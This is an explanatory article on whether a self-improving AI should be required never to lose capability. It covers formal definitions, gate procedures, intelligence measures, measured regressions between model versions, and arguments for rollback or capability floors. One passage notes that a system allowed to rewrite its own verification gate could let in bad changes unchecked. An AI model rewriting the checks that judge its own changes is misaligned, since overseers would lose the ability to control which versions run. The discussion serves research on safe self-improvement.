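# Must a Self-Improving AI Keep Its Intelligence at Every Step? Monotonic Improvement as a Requirement

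## What the requirement says

A self-improving AI changes its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), prompts or tools to become more capable, or builds its own successor. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also be better than people at designing machines, and so would design even better ones. Much of the later writing is about how far this process could go. A narrower question is whether the system may get worse for a while on the way to getting better.

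In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) suggests that we may want only systems "guaranteed not to decrease in intelligence, even temporarily, during the improvement process". He adds that this may be impossible if the space of designs contains local maxima, which are designs that no single permitted change improves although better designs exist. Yampolskiy does not argue for the requirement, but mentions it as one of several properties by which one might classify self-improving systems, near the question of whether people could pause the process partway.

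### Three levels of self-change

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, self-modification, a program rewrites its code without changing the underlying algorithm or getting better at anything. Virus writers use this technique to hide their viruses from detection software, and other programmers use it to make their code hard to reverse-engineer.

A program at the level of self-improvement tunes itself against some measure of success. Genetic algorithms, which vary a set of solutions and keep the fitter ones, are a common example. The gains tend to come early and then stop. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If it is applied to its own source code, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

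Recursive self-improvement also requires each version to be better than the last at making further improvements. Yampolskiy thought that only this level of self-improvement could replace the original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so repeatedly. In 2015 he knew of no working example. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that each step will then yield exponentially more improvement than the one before. The definition doesn't imply this, because a system could keep getting better at improving itself by smaller and smaller amounts.

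In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a conference paper on the same material, Yampolskiy concedes that the levels nest, with recursive improvement a subset of improvement and improvement a subset of modification. The nested usage is more convenient here because self-modification then means any change a system makes to itself, so a change can be named without knowing whether it will help.

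### The requirement as a formula

Let A₀ be the system at the start and A₁, A₂ and so on its successive versions. Let C(A) be a number that measures how capable version A is; choosing that measure is a hard problem of its own. Monotonic improvement requires, for every n,

C(Aₙ₊₁) ≥ C(Aₙ).

This is the "never worse" form. The "strictly better" form replaces ≥ with >. A system that never changes meets the "never worse" form, and so does the self-speeding program above once its gains have run out. The strict form rules out both cases, but it also rules out any change that leaves the score the same, such as tidying the code to make later changes easier. It doesn't guarantee much progress either. If a system starts at a score of 50 and gains 1, then ½, then ¼ and so on, every step is a strict improvement, but the score never reaches 52.

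Yampolskiy's wording requires only that each version be "never worse" than the one before, so every version must also be at least as good as all its ancestors. The words "even temporarily" distinguish this from the much weaker requirement that the final version be at least as good as the first. A process can meet that weaker requirement after any number of temporary losses, meaning falls in capability that a later version reverses.

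"Guaranteed" means that the inequality holds in every run that the procedure producing the versions could generate or, in a weaker probabilistic form, in all but a small stated fraction of them. A log of one run in which the score never dropped doesn't establish this, because luck may explain the result.

### Mahoney's improving sequence

The programmer Matt Mahoney made a more formal attempt before Yampolskiy. In September 2008 he announced a draft paper on recursively self-improving programs to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Reddy (2020) repeats the paper's central definition in *Artificial Superintelligence*. An improving sequence with respect to a goal G is an infinite sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, ... in which each program improves on the previous one with respect to G. P₁ is recursively self-improving if each program also outputs the next one when given the special input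 −1.

Yampolskiy's summary of the draft defines a goal as a function G that assigns a real number to every natural number. P(t) is the number that program P outputs when given t as input and t steps to run, or 0 if it has not finished by then. P has goal G if, past some point, extra running time never lowers G(P(t)) and enough extra time always raises it. One of Reddy's examples is a program that looks for large prime numbers within t steps. If G(x) is x when x is prime and 0 otherwise, then a program that keeps finding larger primes as its time allowance grows has goal G.

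The remaining term is "improves on", and Yampolskiy's restatement of it contains an error. As printed, Q improves on P only if there is a time t at which Q scores higher than P and there is also no such time, which is a contradiction. (The same passage requires both programs to have "goal Q", where it must mean goal G.) The most likely correction is to swap the programs in the second condition, so that Q scores higher than P at some time allowance and P does not score higher than Q at any longer one. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the rest of the definition.

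On that reading, Mahoney's condition requires every new program to outperform its predecessor somewhere, so a standstill does not count as improvement. But the new program may do worse on short runs. For example, a prime-finder that spends its first million steps building a table would do worse than its predecessor when time is short, but would still count as an improvement. A sequence can therefore satisfy Mahoney's condition but violate the inequality when C is measured with a small, fixed time limit.

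Yampolskiy also reports Mahoney's proof that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program, roughly the length of its shortest description, grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because anyone with P₁ and n can recover Pₙ by running the chain forward, and writing down n takes only about log n digits. Yampolskiy infers that little knowledge gain would be possible in practice. But the bound applies to information content, not to the scores, which can keep rising.

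Mahoney soon found a fault in the draft. In a message preserved in the reply by Denis (2008), *Re: A model of RSI*, he granted that his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple goal-directed program that does better when it runs longer. He proposed narrowing the idea so that a self-improving system uses no outside information it lacked at the start, and the agents carrying out the improvement know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test themselves or their offspring for progress towards it. The definition of an improving sequence contains no such test, so it describes the sequence after the fact without providing a mechanism for keeping worse programs out.

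### Incumbent, candidate and gate

Reddy also describes a procedure that uses that mechanism, following a formulation by Wenyi Wang. The system has a current program and a score function. The current program generates a new one. If the new one scores better, it takes over. Otherwise, the current program stays and tries again. The incumbent is the version in charge, which acts and makes the next change. The candidate is the modified version that is not yet in charge, and the gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects it.

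Reddy's worked example has four programs, with p1 the best and p4 the worst. The program p3 starts as the incumbent. It generates p4, which the gate rejects, and then p2, which takes over. Next, p2 generates p1, which also takes over. No candidate can beat p1, so it remains the incumbent. The gate accepts only strict improvements, so each new incumbent is better than the last, even though p3 also generated a program worse than itself.

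Who operates the gate is a separate question. In a June 2008 message on the same list, *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney wanted the parent alone to decide the fitness of its children. Yampolskiy leaves open whether some parts of the code, such as a verification module, must stay the same across generations. He also reports the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's worry about changes to a system's top-level structures, which no higher-level module judges. If the system may rewrite the gate, a bad change to it can let in bad changes everywhere else, so monotonic improvement is no longer guaranteed after the first such change. Having human developers run the gate from outside avoids this circularity, but it is slower and works only if they can judge the candidates.

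### What exactly may not get worse

With these terms it becomes clear that "never less capable" has at least three readings.

On the build reading, every version the system makes must score at least as high as the one before it, even if that version is never put in charge. Reddy's p3 breaks this rule when it generates p4. Any system that learns by trial and error will eventually break it, because it identifies bad changes by making them. A system that complied would have to verify that each change is harmless before making it.

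The in-charge reading applies the requirement only to incumbents, each of which must score at least as high as the one it replaces. The system may build any number of lower-scoring versions, provided the gate stops them. This seems the natural sense of Yampolskiy's sentence, since the system whose intelligence should not decrease is presumably the one that is running. The reading assumes that a candidate under test cannot act outside the test. If it can, the distinction between building a version and putting it in charge becomes less clear.

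The best-kept reading requires only that the highest C among the saved versions never fall. This condition is very easy to meet, because deleting nothing is enough. If a system's successive incumbents score 50, 40 and 30, the system complies as long as it still has the copy that scored 50, even though the version in use scores 30. The condition preserves the option of rollback (restoring an earlier version after a harmful change) but does not require it.

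Suppose a system builds five versions that score 50, 46, 55, 53 and 60, in that order. Whether it has improved monotonically depends on which versions took control of the system and what happened to the old copies.

| Versions that take charge | Build reading | In-charge reading | Best-kept reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, with old copies kept | broken | broken | satisfied |
| All five, each overwriting the last | broken | broken | broken |
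| 50, 55, 53, 60, with old copies kept | broken | broken | satisfied |
| 50, 55, 60 | broken | satisfied | satisfied |

The build reading fails in every row, because 46 follows 50 and 53 follows 55 whatever the gate does. In the last row, the gate rejects both weaker versions, so the score of the version in charge never falls. In the third row, it rejects the version scoring 46 but accepts the one scoring 53, and that single two-point drop is enough to make the in-charge reading fail. The best-kept reading depends only on whether old versions are stored. If they are, the best available score runs 50, 50, 55, 55, 60. If each version overwrites the last, the best available score is the current one, which falls twice.

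The five versions in the table are assumed, and the table doesn't show whether the version scoring 50 could have built the one scoring 55 by itself, or whether the version scoring 46 had to take charge first. If the version scoring 46 had to take charge, the in-charge reading forbids the whole path, and the system stays at 50 unless it finds another path.

A definition can easily blur these differences, as the one on Wang's UBC Wiki project page does. It requires each program in the sequence to have an increasing ability to improve future programs, "monotonically or asymptotically". An ability that rises monotonically never dips, but one that rises only asymptotically presumably may, as long as the long-run trend is upward. A requirement of monotonic improvement rules out the second kind, which this definition allows.

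### Self-improvement in late 2026

Limited self-improvement is now ordinary engineering. Some coding agents edit their own tools and prompts. The system in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions from which new changes can start. At the large laboratories, current models do part of the work on the next model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart of OpenAI's daily spending on AI per researcher, which rose from about $50 in April 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. The figures are OpenAI's own, and they measure how much its researchers use AI rather than how much of the improvement AI is responsible for. Willison's best guess is that spending rose steeply from late July because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Yampolskiy would call the laboratories'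 process indirect recursive improvement, his term for improvement in which people and machines share the work. People still decide which model to put into service, and the old model stays available while they build and test the new one. A failed training run in this setting violates the requirement on the build reading but not on the other two.

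## Which capability must not fall

The inequality C(Aₙ₊₁) ≥ C(Aₙ) rules nothing out until someone chooses what C measures. Suppose a new version plays chess better than the old one but plays poker worse. The change satisfies the requirement if C is the rate of chess wins, but violates it if C is poker winnings. C could also be a single overall score, a separate score for every skill, or the system's ability to make further improvements, and a change that passes under one of these can fail under another.

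### One overall score

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, described as a rule that gives its next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
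- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The rewards set the goal, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on some fixed reference computer.

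The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They want an agent that reasons this way to score well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments.

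The weights determine which skills the requirement protects. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its Υ is very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher. If a self-improving system started as Deep Blue and rewrote itself as this simple program, Υ would rise even though the system could no longer play serious chess.

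If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 30, the simpler one has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight. A version could lose all its reward in the complex environment and make up for it by gaining a millionth as much in the simple one.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", so any practical test must approximate it. If two versions have similar approximate scores, a longer calculation might reverse their order.

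Another difficulty is that an agent's score depends on the choice of reference computer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference computer on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They choose a reference computer that puts heavy weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen rule and gives no further reward once it deviates.

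A similar construction can reverse the ranking of two versions if they act differently after some history that both can reach. It puts nearly all the weight on an environment that replays this history and then rewards only the choice of the version, old or new, that is meant to rank higher.

Switching reference computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, so Legg and Hutter thought the choice would matter little. But a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Leike and Hutter regard the reference computers in their proofs as unnatural, so one could require a "natural" one. However, they also report that the one serious attempt to identify a natural reference computer failed.

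### What an average hides

Developers usually compare real versions of a system by averaging each version's results on a fixed list of tasks. Anyone can compute this score, but it can rise, for example from 60 of 100 tasks solved to 65, while the system loses many of its abilities.

| | New version solves | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version solves | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Old version fails | 17 | 23 | 40 |
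| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The average rises by 5 points, so the change satisfies the requirement, but the system has lost 12 tasks it could do before. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls each such loss a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, here 12 out of 60, or 20%. Given only the totals of 60 and 65, the number of losses could be anywhere from 0 to 35.

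In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured such losses between three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 public questions, 50 times each. Of these questions, 500 tested graduate-level knowledge, 100 were olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tested exact instruction-following. They counted a question as reliably regressed if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

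| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably improved | Questions reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
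| 5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. These are unlikely to be due to chance, because Xu and Wu found no reliable changes when they ran the procedure on 1,000 random shuffles of the version labels.

The mathematics average rose from 45.7% for GPT-5.4 to 53.0% for GPT-5.5, then fell to 48.9% for Sol. The sequence therefore violates the requirement, even though Sol scores higher than GPT-5.4. On the instruction test, most of the drop from GPT-5.5 to Sol depends on the scoring rule. Sol scores 3.9 points lower under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under a looser rule that allows small differences in format.

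These rates may not carry over to ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to improve or get worse. The models are also a company's successive products rather than versions that one system made of itself.

However, other comparisons show a similar mix of gains and losses. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested small models from the Llama and Qwen families on 2,000 questions. The newer Llama model reliably improved on 11.0% of them and got worse on 10.3%. The figures for Qwen were 15.3% and 12.7%.

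*The Regression Tax* (2026) is closer to self-modification, because it tests the effect of adding skill libraries to AI agents without changing the underlying model. Across 18 set-ups the agents gained 553 tasks and lost 324, and every library made the agent fail at least two tasks that it could do without the library. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), an agent rewrote its own skill for 30 rounds without any feedback. With the final version, it failed all 16 attempts at each of 14 tasks that it had solved at least once with the original. The reverse was true of only two tasks.

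Rolling back an update restores what the system had lost, but also removes what it had gained. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

Some apparent losses are due to chance. If both versions answer a four-option question at random, the old one will be right and the new one wrong about 19% of the time (¼ × ¾). *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for this when it counts forgotten answers. Single runs also miss real losses. The nine rows of the table include 202 reliable regressions, but when Xu and Wu drew one run per model, only 87 of them showed up as a change from right to wrong.

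### Every skill separately

The obvious remedy is to drop the average and require Cᵢ(Aₙ₊₁) ≥ Cᵢ(Aₙ) for every skill i. How demanding this is depends on what counts as one skill. If each of the three tests above is a skill, the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 passes, because all three averages rose. If each of the 900 questions is a skill, the move breaks the rule on 56 of them. Finer divisions make failure more likely. With 100 skills, each having an independent 1% chance of falling, about 63% of changes would lower at least one skill.

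In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy doubts that any change could meet the requirement that no capability fall. He writes that "no change is strictly an improvement; it is always a tradeoff" between gains in some areas and losses in others, and asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker.

Yampolskiy gives no proof, and the claim is too strong if taken literally. He counts it as an improvement when a program solves the same problems faster or with less memory. A chess program could also add a poker module without changing its chess code. It would still play chess as well as before, though it would use some more memory and need time to choose the right module. Sheng and Lu demonstrate something similar with language models by sending questions that the new version seems likely to get wrong back to the old one. But no single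 warning sign of a wrong answer worked best for every task and update, so such a system would sometimes choose the wrong version.

A theorem by Leike and Hutter strengthens the objection. A policy is an agent's complete rule for acting, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, even a very stupid one, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments.

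The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a new policy did better than an old one in some environment and worse in none. The two must act differently after some history, where the old policy goes left, say, and the new one goes right. Now construct an environment that replays this history, then gives full reward forever if the agent goes left and none forever if it doesn't. The old policy gets more reward there, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of the old policy. It is computable because a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action.

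In self-modification, the old policy is the incumbent and the new one is the candidate. If the candidate has a higher expected reward in one computable environment, it has a lower one in another. A requirement that covers every computable environment separately would therefore rule out every improvement and permit only changes that leave the expected reward the same everywhere. The system could still make its code faster, because the agent and the environment take turns in this framework and computation time doesn't affect the reward.

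The buddy environment is contrived, but restricting the theorem to simple environments would not exclude it. Leike and Hutter point out that their construction needs only a finite number of states, which the agent partly observes, so the theorem still holds for the much smaller class of partially observable environments with finitely many states.

The result doesn't hold for a finite list of tasks. A candidate that solves the 60 tasks its predecessor solved and 5 more has improved without getting worse at any task on the list. It may do worse in environments outside the list, but the requirement no longer covers them.

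A less trivial exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the full state and no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter note that, if the agent also looks further ahead as time passes, a single learning policy can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance in all of these environments. A candidate with this policy could therefore replace any incumbent without having worse eventual performance in any of them. But eventual performance does not count the period when the agent is still trying out bad actions, which is when a temporary loss would occur.

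So the requirement can cover every skill only if someone limits the list of skills or the kinds of environment. Within a limited list, losses are avoidable in principle, but the measurements above suggest that they are common in practice, on ordinary questions as well as contrived ones. The theorem shows only that a loss exists somewhere, not how large it is or whether the system will ever encounter it.

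### The ability to improve further

For recursive self-improvement, a version's current abilities may matter less than what it can become. Legg and Hutter discuss the psychologist H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster but makes mistakes the adult would avoid.

In their numerical example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has earned 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. Which agent is better therefore depends on how many rounds are counted.

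A similar choice is whether the measure counts later changes. The adult scores higher if the measure tests each version as it stands, with no further learning or self-modification, but the child may score higher if the measure counts what each version later becomes.

Yampolskiy reports an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that links the two measures. If an AI can build a slightly more capable one, and that one can do the same, repeating the process leads to superintelligence. The argument assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design further systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He also notes that this could fail because the ability to design better software may not correlate with any of the properties we want to amplify. He calls this the correlation obstacle.

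A system's task score could rise while its ability to improve itself falls. A coding system might raise its test score by adding hundreds of special cases to its own code, leaving a program that is much harder to change. Removing them would lower the score but make later improvements easier. Yampolskiy also suggests that a system might become too complex to understand itself. It could start out able to analyse its own code completely and lose that ability as it improved. This is speculation, but if it happened, a rising task score would not reveal the loss.

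A requirement that the ability to improve never fall can fail a system that never gets worse at its task. The self-speeding program from the previous section never became slower, but each version produced a smaller gain than the one before, so its ability to improve fell at every step until the gains ran out. The same would happen to any system that approaches a limit. Checkers, which researchers have solved, has such a limit because a perfect player cannot improve.

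Whether a system meets the requirement can also depend on the unit used to measure improvement. If its score rises from 50 to 60 to 70, it gains 10 points each time, so its ability to improve is constant in points. But as a percentage of the current score, the gain falls from 20% to about 17%, which violates the requirement.

The most direct test is to let a version build descendants and score them, as some work on self-editing coding agents tries to do. This takes longer than scoring the version itself and still requires a task score for the descendants.

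### Testing above the tester's own level

Any of these measures needs someone or something to apply it. Yampolskiy points out that a system aiming for higher intelligence across all environments would have to test for intelligence above its own level, and nobody knows how to do that. Tests for people have a similar limit, because the science of measuring intelligence beyond the human range has hardly begun.

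Suppose the incumbent writes a test of 100 questions and an answer key with 5 wrong answers. The incumbent scores 100 by its own key. A candidate that answers every question correctly scores 95, so the gate rejects it as a loss. The incumbent can therefore recognise a candidate as good as itself, but not a better one.

The problem is less serious where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A weak program can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and two chess programs can play each other without a referee who understands chess. The problem is most serious for work such as making long-term plans or choosing which research to pursue, where assessing the result takes much the same skill as producing it.

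Even tests with known answers stop being informative as models change. Xu and Wu screened eleven public tests for questions that at least one of their three models answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. On several widely used tests, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, at most 27% of the sampled questions qualified. The rest were of little use for comparing the models.

Even a tester with a perfect answer key can check only a finite number of cases. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example with numbers written in binary. One rule outputs 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1. Another outputs the third digit from the right. The two rules agree on 3, 5 and 6 but disagree on 1, so testing only the first three numbers cannot distinguish them. If the tester knows that the correct rule depends only on those three digits and has this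 simple form, three well-chosen questions are enough to determine its output for every number. Lu also proves that no general procedure can extract that kind of knowledge from arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates to compare.

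## The arguments for never allowing a loss

Yampolskiy names the requirement but doesn't argue for it. Other writing on self-improvement gives reasons to fear a loss, from which one can build at least five arguments. Each might support the full requirement, that no version in charge may score below its predecessor, or only a weaker rule.

A weaker rule is a capability floor, which fixes a level F and requires C(Aₙ) ≥ F for every version in charge. If the floor is 45 and successive versions in charge score 50, 46, 55, 53 and 60, the system complies even though it gets worse twice. Monotonic improvement forbids both drops. It works like a floor that rises to the current score after every change, so a system that satisfies it also satisfies any fixed floor at or below its starting score.

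Rollback is weaker in a different way, because it allows a loss of intelligence and then restores the earlier version. Developers could also limit what an impaired version may do, for example by keeping it in a test environment.

### The weakened version makes the next change

1. After a loss, the weakened version is in charge, so it makes the next change and judges whether to keep it.
2. A less capable version makes worse changes and judges them less well.
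3. A loss therefore lowers the chance that the next change is a gain, and the system may never recover.
4. So no version in charge should be less capable than its predecessor.

The doubtful premise is that less capable versions make worse changes. Chalmers (2010) relies on a similar premise, the proportionality thesis, when he argues in *The Singularity* that self-improvement could lead to superintelligence.

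That argument is an induction. AI₁ is the first AI more intelligent than any human, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later AIₙ₊₁ is a system created by AIₙ that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. If AI₁ exists, and each AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ unless something like a disaster or a lack of motivation prevents it, the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence. The proportionality thesis supports the step from n to n + 1. If AIₙ is more intelligent than its creator by δ, it can design systems that are more intelligent by δ than any its creator could design.

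The induction shows that rising at every step is enough to pass every level, but it doesn't show that every step must rise. Each AIₙ₊₁ exceeds its creator by definition, so the induction doesn't cover what happens after a fall. A system that repeatedly gains 10 points and then loses 5 scores 100, 110, 105, 115, 110, 120 and so on, and it also passes every level eventually.

Monotonic improvement is also not enough for the induction, which relies on a minimum step size that monotonic improvement doesn't guarantee. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. In a reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answers that the fixed δ rules out such a series.

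Under Chalmers's formal version of the proportionality thesis, if one system has 10% more of some ability than another, the best system it can create has at least 10% more of that ability than the best the other can create. Applied in reverse, this means that a system that loses ability also lowers the limit on what it can build next. If every system can build a successor 10% better than itself, a system at 100 that falls to 90 can then climb to 99 and to about 109. Had it improved in all three rounds, it would have reached about 133. The fall sets the system back about two rounds of improvement but does not prevent recovery.

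The system can't recover if 90 is too low for it to build anything better than itself. Chalmers calls the level at which a system can do this a takeoff point. The need to stay above that point is a reason for a capability floor rather than a ban on every fall. His restricted version of the induction also supports a floor, since it requires only some property φ such that a system with φ can always produce a more intelligent system that also has φ, and staying above a floor could be such a property. It is also unclear whether the thesis applies to the version at 90, because the formal statement covers only systems that arise through a sequence with "ever-increasing" values of the ability.

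The thesis may be false. Chalmers lists three ways it could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, it may correlate poorly with the ability to design, or returns may diminish. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for rapid growth to superintelligence rests on scientifically implausible assumptions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains on problems such as chess and protein folding. This evidence is indirect because it concerns hardware rather than the ability to design AI. But if large gains in intelligence bring only small gains in design ability, small losses in intelligence should reduce that ability only slightly.

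Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which describes a coding system that modifies itself. They report that when they kept only the newest agent, a bad change made later gains harder. In their main run, which kept an archive of earlier agents, scores fell twice along the line leading to the best agent and recovered both times. They assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself.

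*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reanalysed the system's logs and found no sign that lower-scoring parents make less effective edits. For every 10 points higher a parent scored, the gain from its edit tended to be about 1.5 points smaller (95% confidence interval from 3.5 points smaller to 0.2 larger). But a parent that scored 10 points above another had children that scored about 6.5 points higher on average. A loss can therefore hold a system back because later versions start lower, even if the weakened version edits as well as before.

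The logs also contain some evidence for the premise. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems in real software, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when each agent edited itself. When the initial agent edited all its descendants, only 33% of attempts did, and that rate fell during the run. An editor that doesn't improve may become less reliable as the code it edits changes, though a fixed editor is not quite the same as a weakened one.

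These findings may not carry over to systems that change more of themselves. The same language model powered the editing throughout, a separate model diagnosed the failures, and a benchmark measured the results. A bad change to an agent's code left most of that process intact, but a system that damaged its own weights might lose much more of it.

The proper way to test the premise is to give the strong and weakened versions the same starting system and budget, then compare the successors they build. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Of the 26 studies they found that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 had compared an earlier and a later procedure this way.

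Even if the premise holds, the weakened version has to make the next change only if no better version is available. If the system has saved a copy of its predecessor, that copy can try again instead. The argument therefore supports rollback, and requiring intelligence to stay at or above the takeoff point in case rollback fails.

### Some losses are final

1. A self-improving system repairs itself by editing itself.
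2. A loss of capability can destroy its ability to edit.
3. A system that can no longer edit itself cannot repair that loss.
4. So the system should never accept a loss.

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) describes how a program could break itself by editing its own code. A program that rewrites the lines it is executing may crash, so it would have to edit a copy and restart. If the new code contains an error, something must be able to stop it and restore the original. The Darwin Gödel Machine deals with this problem by discarding agents that cannot edit code.

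Such failures can be common. In the self-editing run on SWE-bench, He's figures imply that 51% of attempts didn't yield a working agent. At that failure rate, a system that overwrote itself at every attempt would have less than a 3% chance of still working after five attempts, assuming the attempts were independent.

Even a system whose changes usually help can destroy itself. Suppose that each change raises capability by one unit with probability 0.6 and lowers it by one with probability 0.4. The system starts three units above the level at which self-editing fails. Let r be the chance that it ever drops one unit below its present level. It may drop at once, with probability 0.4. Or it may first rise, with probability 0.6, after which it has to drop two units, with probability r². So

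r = 0.4 + 0.6r².

The solutions are r = 1 and r = 2/3. If r were 1, the system would be certain to fall to every lower level eventually, which is impossible when it gains 0.2 units per change on average. So r = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and the chance of ever dropping three units is (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 0.30.

The calculation assumes that changes are independent, that the odds are the same at every level, that the system can keep changing and improving without limit, and that nobody repairs it once it fails. The result also depends heavily on the starting margin. A system that starts ten units above the failure level has only a 1.7% chance of reaching it.

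If weaker versions make worse changes, the risk is higher. Suppose the chance of a gain drops to 0.5 when the system is two units above the failure level and to 0.4 when it is one unit above. The chance of eventual failure from the same starting point then rises from 30% to 43%.

Restoring the last version after every fall removes the risk. The system can still drop from three units to two, but it returns to three before making another change. This works only if something detects the fall, the saved copy is intact, and restoring it doesn't depend on the damaged version. Rollback also speeds up progress in this example, from 0.2 units per change to 0.6, because the example assumes that no gain depends on an earlier loss.

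A capability floor also removes the risk. If the gate rejects only changes that would take the system to the failure level, the system can fall from three units to one and still recover. In practice, the floor should leave a margin for measurement error.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "some losses are final" to "accept no loss." A coding system that forgets how to play chess can still edit its code and relearn the game. The system must keep its ability to edit, or have an outside way to restore that ability. Banning every loss would make sense if nobody could tell in advance which losses are final and no saved copy would survive, but keeping a copy is usually much easier than guaranteeing that the system never loses an ability.

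### The system acts while impaired

1. The version in charge acts in the world.
2. A less capable version does more harm through its mistakes.
3. Later improvements cannot undo some of that harm.
4. So no version in charge should be less capable than its predecessor.

This argument still applies when bad changes can be rolled back. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a bad change raises its error rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Restoring the old version that night brings the rate back down but doesn't undo the 20 extra errors already made. If one of them released a dangerous chemical, it may not matter much that the system was impaired for only a day.

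However, a less capable version is not always more harmful. Turchin compares an AI that completes all ten tasks at a complexity of 100 with one that completes nine out of ten at 110 and fails badly on the other. He treats their average performance as equal, but would want the first AI in a self-driving car and the second in scientific research. He argues that consistent results matter more for safety than peak performance does.

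With slightly different numbers, his example becomes an objection to the requirement. If the second AI completes nine tasks at a complexity of 112 and scores zero on the tenth, its average is 100.8. Moving from the first AI to the second then counts as an improvement, although the car now fails once in every ten tasks. Going back to the first AI would reduce the harm but violate the requirement. A weaker version may also be safer because it lacks the skill to do some kinds of damage.

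One could reply that C should measure reliability instead. That makes the argument stronger, but a floor such as a fixed maximum error rate would often be enough. A rule that no version may err more often than the one before it would forbid even a change from one error in a billion decisions to two.

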